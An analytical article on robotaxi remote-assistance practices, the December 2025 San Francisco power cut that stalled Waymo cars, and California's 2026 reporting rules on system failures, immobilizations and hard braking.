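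Waymo's cars may send remote agents requests for context even when they can confidently proceed. Waymo wrote to Markey that the cars resolve "a vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent replies. Many of those requests were probably false alarms, although some real obstacles also go away, such as a delivery van that pulls out. If Waymo studied only the answered requests, it would see the cases that lasted longest and overestimate how often its cars need help.

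Waymo used this to argue that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of its system. The number is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, but it would help outsiders assess the monitors, particularly if Waymo split it into requests that resolved without help, requests where the answer confirmed the car's plan and requests where the answer changed the plan. Markey had also asked for the proportion of requests that changed the plan. Waymo said that its rate of requests per mile had fallen materially, but it withheld the rate as a trade secret, so outsiders can't check the claim.

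We can't calculate the rate from its staffing figures either. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, which drive over 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 an hour. If every agent answered a request every 30 seconds without a break, they could handle 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate of answered requests could be anywhere below that.

Tesla's letter omits the question about frequency, but it describes a larger role for the staff. Tesla's operators can change the vehicle's path and, as a last resort, take control at 2 miles an hour or less and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Remote driving of this kind is a takeover. Waymo says its agents never drive the cars. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had not used it outside training. Counting "remote sessions" at both companies would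 therefore combine brief answers with actual driving.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. It suggests that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. That depends on the kind of help, since confirming that a seat is clean is different from choosing a path around a fire engine. May Mobility's letter fairly objects that companies don't measure these rates in a standard way and that comparisons could mislead. But a company could remove much of the problem by publishing its definition with its rate, and its own trend would be informative even without a comparison to competitors.

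Waymo and Tesla both say they log remote sessions and review some or all of them. They could therefore estimate how often agents give wrong answers, as when a Waymo agent misjudged the school bus in Austin, but neither letter gives an error rate.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

The power cut caused by a fire at a San Francisco substation strained Waymo's entire remote help system at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

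This timeline combines what Waymo (2026) told the CPUC with the city's records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
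| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble with the cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and Waymo retrieved the other cars or had them moved. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says Waymo retrieved at least 63. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it apparently counted stops as vehicles, since only 829 were there.

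At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many of its cars had stalled, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it voluntarily made the total public, but continued to claim confidentiality for all other stoppage data. The city still couldn't see where the stops had happened or how long each had lasted.

### What the city's records missed

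The city's own list contains 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The 42 incidents are fewer than the retrievals and equal to less than 3% of the stops Waymo logged, although the city's and Waymo's periods differ by an hour or two at each end. People may not have thought a two-minute stop in heavy traffic was worth reporting, and city staff had more urgent work than recording incidents.

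The small overlap between the sources of the 42 reports suggests that the list was incomplete. SFMTA traced 32 incidents to the city's 311 information line, seven to 911, three to fire department leaders and three to transit operators. These add up to 45, so presumably three incidents reached the city by two routes. If each of those three involved 311 and one other source, the capture-recapture formula gives 32 × 13 / 3, or about 139 reportable incidents. Three overlaps are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a person who has called 311 has little reason to call 911 as well, which pushes the estimate up. But if the city had heard about nearly every incident, the sources should have overlapped much more.

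Waymo's records had gaps too. The company knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand during the outage, while city crews had documented at least four. Matching the two lists event by event would show which events were absent from each. SFMTA asked for such a joint review, which would require the locations and times that Waymo keeps confidential.

### Caution that blocked the road

A request at a dark signal was a false alarm if the car could have gone ahead safely without it. Many of the requests probably were false alarms, since Waymo later changed the software so that its cars make them less often. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if each of the 1,593 long stops had been at a different dark signal, the cars would have crossed most of the signals without a long wait. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

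The high share of cars that drove on doesn't settle this, because some did so only after getting an answer. Waymo says in its filing that only an expert's review of each stop could establish whether the help had been necessary. Nobody has published such a review for that evening.

A request that needs no response causes a delay of a few seconds on a normal day, but on 20 December it could mean a blocked junction. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. At 5:32 p.m., firefighters went to a burning building near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocked one of the units on the way. Ten minutes after dispatchers first called Waymo, one of them was still on hold. Seven of the city's 42 incidents involved blocked transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

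The published accounts don't trace each of these blockages to a request at a dark signal. The car at the substation, for example, was in the way hours before the requests surged. But Waymo itself says delayed answers left some cars standing at junctions and added to the congestion, so caution caused at least part of the harm. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes the company's choice as one between caution and letting other traffic move.

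### Why the answers took so long

The delays occur because many requests share a cause. On an ordinary day, a car that meets a strange obstacle in Phoenix and another that hesitates in Los Angeles send unrelated requests. During a power cut, hundreds of cars send requests about the same problem within minutes.

An invented example shows how suddenly this can overwhelm the staff. Suppose 30 agents can answer questions about dark signals and need 45 seconds for each, so together they manage 40 a minute. Each car in the dark area drives for four minutes, asks about a signal and waits for the answer. With 100 cars, the agents receive at most 25 questions a minute and reply promptly. With 400 cars, prompt replies would bring 100 questions a minute, which is more than they can handle. The waiting time then settles at about

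cars / answers per minute − minutes of driving = 400 / 40 − 4 = 6 minutes

Each car would spend six minutes of every ten stopped at a junction. There are four times as many cars, but the wait has risen from under a minute to six minutes. Every request now produces a stoppage event, even though the monitors behave the same way in both cases.

According to a commentary at Stanford CIS, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system handles each car's request separately. The power cut that stranded the cars also reached Waymo's depots, which made it harder to bring the cars in.

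Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That reasonably describes the queue, and Waymo could have suspended its service earlier. But the software relied on prompt answers to requests for remote help, so whoever set the threshold for sending a request also made an assumption about how many cars would send one at once. A developer can't choose that threshold well by testing a single car.

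Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Doing so before cars got stuck might have kept the queue short in San Francisco. Waymo now has an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It in effect monitors the whole fleet, and it too can give false alarms or miss real problems.

### An evening that disappears in the average

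The 1,593 stops would hardly show up in a yearly rate. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover 208 million miles in a year, so that evening would add only one stop per 130,000 miles. A reader could not tell from the yearly figure that the stops happened in one part of one city within eleven hours and held up an ambulance.

The power cut is also hard to see in the complaint rate. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*, an unofficial summary of the CPUC's files, gives 13 complaints per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025, when the power cut happened, and 15 for the quarter before. Waymo completed about 3.7 million trips in the last quarter, so even 42 extra complaints would have added only about one per 100,000.

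These 1,593 stops came from a single power cut, so they aren't independent, and the usual 95% range of about 5% either way doesn't apply. The next power cut could produce 50 stops or 5,000, depending on the time of day, the size of the fleet and the number of agents on duty. Companies could show this clustering by publishing the worst hour of each quarter alongside the average, or by grouping stops that share a cause.

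Tesla's record from the same day is not a good basis for comparison either. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its ride-hailing cars in San Francisco had completed every trip without interruption. Those cars used driver assistance, and each had a person in the driver's seat who could deal with the dark signals. California's reports would not have shown how often these people took over, which could have been at every junction or at none.

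### Fewer questions at dark signals

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out to give its cars more information when they reach a dark signal. Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said at a city hearing in March that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent another queue like the one in December.

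Dropping confirmation requests at dark traffic signals also raises the threshold for an alarm. Suppose that in 1,000 such requests, an agent would have confirmed the car's plan 990 times and told it to wait 10 times. Without the requests, Waymo avoids 990 needless delays, but the cars have to recognize the other 10 cases themselves. The number of long stops would fall sharply whether or not the cars recognized those cases. To find out if they did, Waymo would have to check its recordings for cars that entered a dark junction when they should have waited.

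## What California has required since 2026: system failures, immobilizations and hard braking

Waymo voluntarily disclosed the number of long stops during San Francisco's power cut. On 28 April 2026, four months after the power cut, California adopted rules that require companies to report some of their stranded vehicles to the DMV. The rules also ended disengagement reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilizations and hard braking among the new safety metrics.

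### Why the DMV gave up disengagement reports

The California DMV's 2025 draft would have widened the disengagement reports, and it defined system failures only in the rules for deployed vehicles. In its explanation of the final text, the DMV writes that unnamed "stakeholders" advocated using system failures as a metric for testing too, because disengagement reports could lead to burdensome over-reporting of routine switch-offs. These stakeholders may include more than the autonomous vehicle industry, since the DMV credits some changes specifically to that industry elsewhere, but the testing companies had the most to gain from lighter reporting requirements.

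The agency argued that disengagement reports gave no "meaningful safety insights". It wanted data that reflect "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". This answers Koopman's objection that the old reports penalized caution. If a takeover counts only after a malfunction, a nervous driver no longer raises the count. But the old reports also captured takeovers in which the driver reacted to a hazard the system had missed, and a rule that excludes cautious takeovers may exclude these necessary ones too.

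In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, praised the rules as "a clear, workable path to test and deploy". State senator Dave Cortese called the vehicles "unfinished technology" and wanted more oversight, including a limit on how many one remote operator can monitor. Neither mentioned the disengagement reports in the remarks quoted.

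### Who reports what, and from when

| Report | Vehicles | Frequency | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | Test vehicles with a safety driver | Monthly | The driver takes over in response to a malfunction |
| System failure | Deployed Level 3 cars | Quarterly | The person in the driver's seat does the same |
| Immobilization | Driverless test vehicles | Monthly | The vehicle stops in an active travel lane, and a person has to retrieve or drive it |
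| Immobilization | Deployed Level 4 and 5 vehicles | Quarterly | The same |
| Hard braking | All test vehicles | Monthly | The system brakes harder than a set threshold |
| Mileage | All test and deployed vehicles | Monthly or quarterly | None |

The California DMV's testing rules require monthly reports starting 120 days after the rules take effect, and quarterly reports starting with the first full quarter. If the rules took effect on 28 April 2026, the monthly requirement began on 26 August, the first full month was September, and the first full quarter was July to September.

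The last disengagement reports covered testing through November 2025. Unless the DMV collected the data some other way, nearly nine months of test drives after that are in neither the old reports nor the new ones. The new reports also count different events, so they couldn't continue the old trend in miles per disengagement even without the gap.

### System failures

The rules define a system failure as a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving "on a sustained basis", such as when its driving is "degraded or inhibited". A company has to report each time a safety driver took over in response to such a failure, "irrespective of the results of simulations" of what would have happened otherwise.

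According to the DMV's explanation of the rule, companies must report only system failures that led a safety driver to take over, although one sentence in the rule seems to cover all system failures. A company therefore still doesn't have to report a switch to a backup module, even though the monitor worked in that case.

It is less clear whether a mistake counts as a system failure when all the car's parts are working. Suppose a perception network fails to recognize a pedestrian, no monitor fires and the safety driver brakes. On a narrow reading, nothing has malfunctioned, because the network did what its training had prepared it to do. Missing one pedestrian also doesn't obviously prevent the system from driving "on a sustained basis". On a broad reading, a system that is about to hit someone is not driving reliably, and its performance is clearly degraded. The form's list of causes supports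 the broad reading, since it includes weather, construction and the actions of other road users, but it isn't conclusive, because any of these can also accompany a broken part.

Uber's system reported no failure during the trip that ended in the fatal Tempe crash. If the driver had looked up earlier and steered away, a company that read the rule narrowly could have argued that it had nothing to report.

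The ten invented takeovers that produced totals of 10, 7 and 4 under the old rule can also be used to test the new one. Three involved something that had stopped working properly: a lost connection between computers, a rounding error in a location check and a sensor that needed calibrating. A company that reads the rule narrowly reports only those three. A company that reads it broadly reports five, adding the takeovers in which the car would otherwise have hit a pedestrian or run a red light.

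The cases of the cyclist and the drifting truck reveal a gap in the ban on simulations. In both, a replay showed that the car would have coped. The company may not use that result to leave out a system failure that would have caused no harm, but it can say that there was no failure, and the replay is its best evidence for saying so. The ban does not specify who decides whether there was a malfunction, or how.

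Under the narrow reading, all three entries come from takeovers that the system started, and the company leaves out the two hazards that the monitors missed. A reader could wrongly conclude that the monitors had caught everything.

If a false alarm shuts down the driving system, as in Fremont, and a safety driver takes over, the false alarm would probably count as a system failure too. But if the alarm came only from an oversensitive threshold, the monitor worked as designed, so a company could examine the log, find nothing wrong with the car and leave the event out.

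The reports can therefore contain correct alarms, false alarms and misses, but they have no field to distinguish them. The new rule no longer requires companies to state whether the system or the driver started the takeover. Suppose a camera fails on two test cars. On one, the system detects the failure and alerts the driver. On the other, the driver feels the car drift and grabs the wheel before any alert. Both entries could read "camera failure, driver took over", even though the monitor missed the second failure. Companies must describe the cause in plain language, and some may mention who noticed it. An analyst could sort the entries using these remarks, as researchers did with the old reports, but the results would again depend on how each company writes its descriptions.

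The new entries are also better because they give the date and time of each takeover and its position to four decimal places of latitude and longitude, or about 11 meters from north to south. If nine failures happen within an hour or at one junction, an analyst can see this and treat them as one problem. The required details do not include the software version, so a bad release would still show up only as a cluster of dates.

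For any system failure, the DMV can also demand up to 30 seconds of data from before the event, including camera footage with the objects the system was tracking. These data would often be enough to tell a miss from a correct alarm, but the DMV has to ask for them, and the rules do not provide for a random sample.

### Immobilizations

A driverless vehicle is immobilized when it stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue driving itself, and needs a person to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report gives the time, place, vehicle and number of minutes until somebody moved it. It also states whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with the scene of an emergency, or stood on rail tracks.

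An immobilization report does not have to give the reason the vehicle stopped. A robotaxi that halted because its brakes were failing would produce the same kind of entry as one that halted because of a rounding error. The reports can thus include both correct and false alarms, with no way to tell them apart. A miss could appear only indirectly, for example if a car drove into wet concrete without detecting it and got stuck.

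The immobilization count excludes vehicles that detect a fault and park at the curb, and trucks that reach the shoulder. Suppose a company's monitors stop its cars 100 times in a month for faults that need a technician. In 70 cases the car reaches the curb and in 30 it blocks a lane, so the company reports 30 immobilizations. It then improves the cars' ability to pull over, and the following month only 15 of 150 stops leave a car in a lane. Other drivers are better off, but anyone who uses the reported number to track monitor alarms will think they fell by half, when they actually rose by half.

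Of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the power cut, fewer than 64 would count as immobilizations under the DMV's definition, because the cars drove on by themselves after the rest of the stops. The CPUC's count of stoppage events for the same evening could be many times larger. Conversely, if a remote driver moves a car after 40 seconds, the DMV counts an immobilization, but the stop is too short for the CPUC to count.

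The form complicates this by listing "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the actions that cleared the lane. A remote assistant only advises a vehicle that still drives itself, and under the definition such a vehicle was not immobilized. The option may be left over from an earlier draft, since the DMV changed the definition during the rulemaking. It may also cover cases where a person first tried to retrieve the car and an assistant's command then worked. A company that read the option literally could report every stop that ended with advice from a remote assistant. Its total for the evening of the power cut could then be anywhere between about 60 and 1,593.

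The form helps identify events that share a cause. Companies must state whether several of their vehicles were immobilized at the same time within 50 meters of each other. Two cars stuck two blocks apart in the same power cut would not meet that test, but their times and positions would show the connection.

*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a rule that penalizes companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Companies must report on the immobilization form how many minutes the vehicle was immobilized and any emergency vehicle it blocked, so their own reports could be used as evidence against them. This gives them a reason to clear the road quickly, but also to record a later start time for the immobilization.

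### Hard braking

Companies must report hard braking by the driving system if the vehicle decelerates at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, loses at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles an hour), and is on a road with a posted speed limit of 35 miles an hour or higher. Braking at 5 meters per second squared for half a second removes only 2.5 meters per second, so the vehicle must brake a little harder or longer to reach the 3 meters per second threshold.

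For each event, the company states what the system perceived: another vehicle, a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, an object on the road, a roadside object, or "no recognized object". It also gives the distance to the object and the closing rate. From these an analyst can estimate how hard the car needed to brake. If the object keeps its speed, the car avoids contact by braking at

required deceleration = closing rate² / (2 × distance)

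A car closing at 10 meters per second on a vehicle 60 meters ahead needs to brake at only about 0.8 meters per second squared (100 / 120) to avoid hitting it. If it braked at 6, it probably overreacted, unless the vehicle ahead was braking hard too. At a distance of 8 meters, it needs about 6.3 (100 / 16), so hard braking was necessary. The car may have braked so late because the system had overlooked the object, or because a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van. No earlier public record of these vehicles' testing in California allowed even this rough check of whether a response was needed.

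The entries with "no recognized object" may be the closest thing to public data on false alarms, because a car that brakes hard without recognizing an object often had no reason to brake. But the category can also include legitimate braking, such as a late stop at a red light or an emergency stop after a computer failure, and braking for real objects that the system could not classify.

The category for reports with no recognized object also leaves out many false alarms, because the company reports what the system perceived, not what was there. If the system mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the company reports a vulnerable road user. Suppose a company files 200 reports, 20 of them with no recognized object, and video shows that 12 of those 20 were false alarms, as were 18 of the other 180. Counting the reports in the category would give 20 false alarms, but there were actually 30, only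 12 of which were in the category.

The reports leave out false alarms that cause gentler braking or happen on slower streets. A car that slows from 20 to 10 meters per second at a steady 3 meters per second squared, for no reason, can startle the driver behind, but it stays below the reporting threshold. A normal minimal risk maneuver under the UN's rules for Level 3 cars also stays below it, because those rules allow at most 4 meters per second squared. Hard braking on streets with speed limits of 25 or 30 miles an hour isn't reported either, although many false alarms over pedestrians and parked cars presumably happen there.

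Hard braking is also an action of the driving system, with or without an alarm from a monitor. The reports are therefore closer to a test of perception than of the monitors that check it. They contain no misses except late reactions, because a car that fails to brake produces no braking event. If the safety driver brakes hard instead, the event counts at most as a system failure, since the system did not do the braking.

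### Mileage, and vehicles in paid service

The monthly mileage reports list each test vehicle's autonomous miles separately for testing with and without a safety driver. This separation corrects a problem in the old statewide figures, where driverless miles could make disengagements look rarer. Analysts can now divide system failures by the miles with a safety driver present to take over, and immobilizations by driverless miles.

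Hard-braking counts still lack a proper denominator. They include only events on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more, but the mileage is not split by speed limit. A company that moves its testing from city streets to faster roads could report three times as many events per mile with the same car.

The California DMV requires companies to report immobilizations and mileage quarterly for deployed vehicles. This fills part of the old gap in data on paid service, but it doesn't cover hard braking. A company applying for a deployment permit submits the hard-braking events from the preceding 12 months, and afterward it has to keep reporting them only for its test fleet. Hard-braking reports are the best public clue to false alarms, and they will therefore be missing for the cars that carry paying passengers.

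Level 3 cars have their own version of the system failure report. These reports should contain many alarms and few missed failures, because the person in the driver's seat will mostly act on a request from the car or on a failure too obvious to ignore. A takeover at the end of the car's operational design domain does not count, since nothing has failed. For privately owned cars, the manufacturer can omit the date, time, place and vehicle number, which would prevent an analyst from grouping events with a common cause.

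The rules lift the ban on testing heavy trucks, so the record will include them for the first time. Before deployment, developers must test the trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. They may drive some of these miles in other states if they give California the corresponding data on failures and braking. The DMV could then learn about early faults on a Texas highway, for example, but only through a permit application.

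### How much the public will see

Companies must give the DMV a redacted version of their applications and of other data it requests, and justify each redaction. The redacted version may be disclosed under the state's public records law. The rules protect trade secrets but do not list which fields of the new reports a company may withhold. If Waymo succeeded with a confidentiality claim like the one it made to the CPUC, the public could lose access to the times and positions that make the new entries more useful than the old ones.

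The DMV has more leverage over data that companies submit to it directly, because it can suspend or restrict a company's deployment permit if the data are incorrect or misleading. This threat works better for plain facts such as mileage than for vaguely defined terms such as "malfunction", since a company that reads the term narrowly has not obviously misled anyone.

It is unclear whether the DMV has published any data from the new reports. The figures that circulated in November 2026 were about crashes. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) took them from a California crash dashboard, which showed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in the year to 19 November. Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of them, or 94%, but that share means little without each company's mileage, which the quarterly mileage reports could supply.

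### The freeway restriction of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called the repeated incursions into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said similar incidents had occurred on 18 May (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

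Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June for failing to recognize closed ramps and construction zones. The recall report described more than a dozen incursions (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The DMV said the November incidents came after these corrections and despite an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

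The DMV cannot have learned of any of the incidents it named from the routine reports. The May incidents happened before the reporting duty began. For events in November, the monthly reports on immobilizations were due in mid-December, the monthly reports on hard braking on 30 December, and the quarterly reports on 31 December. Earlier reports may have added to the agency's concern, but it does not mention them in its published reasons.

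Most of these events would not belong in the reports anyway:

| Event | System failure | Immobilization | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails, and the safety driver takes over | Yes | No | No |
| The car overlooks a lane closure, and the safety driver takes over | Disputed | No | No |
| A driverless test car overlooks a closure and drives through it | No | No | No |
| The same car gets stuck among the cones, and a worker drives it out | No | Yes | No |
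| A driverless test car brakes hard at the first cone on a freeway | No | No | Yes |

A car that enters a closure without an alarm and drives on has missed a hazard, and this is the only outcome that none of the three reports records. The least cautious car in the table's last three rows is therefore the only one without an entry.

Police can fill some of this gap. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company has to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. A notice from the patrol officers on Interstate 280 could have reached the agency before 11 November, though the press coverage does not mention one. Like the cameras on Austin's school buses, these notices come from an observer independent of the car and cover only what that observer sees.

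The DMV was able to act without a rate because the 2026 rules allow it to restrict a fleet's roads, hours or size immediately if there is a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it can finish an investigation. Three cars among construction workers can meet that standard even without a collision. Lifting the restriction is harder because Waymo must show that its corrections work.

Waymo is continuing freeway tests with safety drivers. If a driver takes over because the car is heading into a closed lane, the company could leave the event out of its monthly report on the narrow reading of "malfunction", although the form lists construction as a cause. A complete list of these takeovers would still not show how many closures the cars had handled correctly, and the DMV would need both numbers. If the cars met 300 active closures and entered none, the agency could be 95% confident that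 they enter fewer than about 1 in 100, provided the closures were a fair sample. After only ten closures without an error, the rate could still be as high as about one in four. The new rules do not require companies to count closures, but the DMV can ask Waymo for the number before it reopens the freeways.
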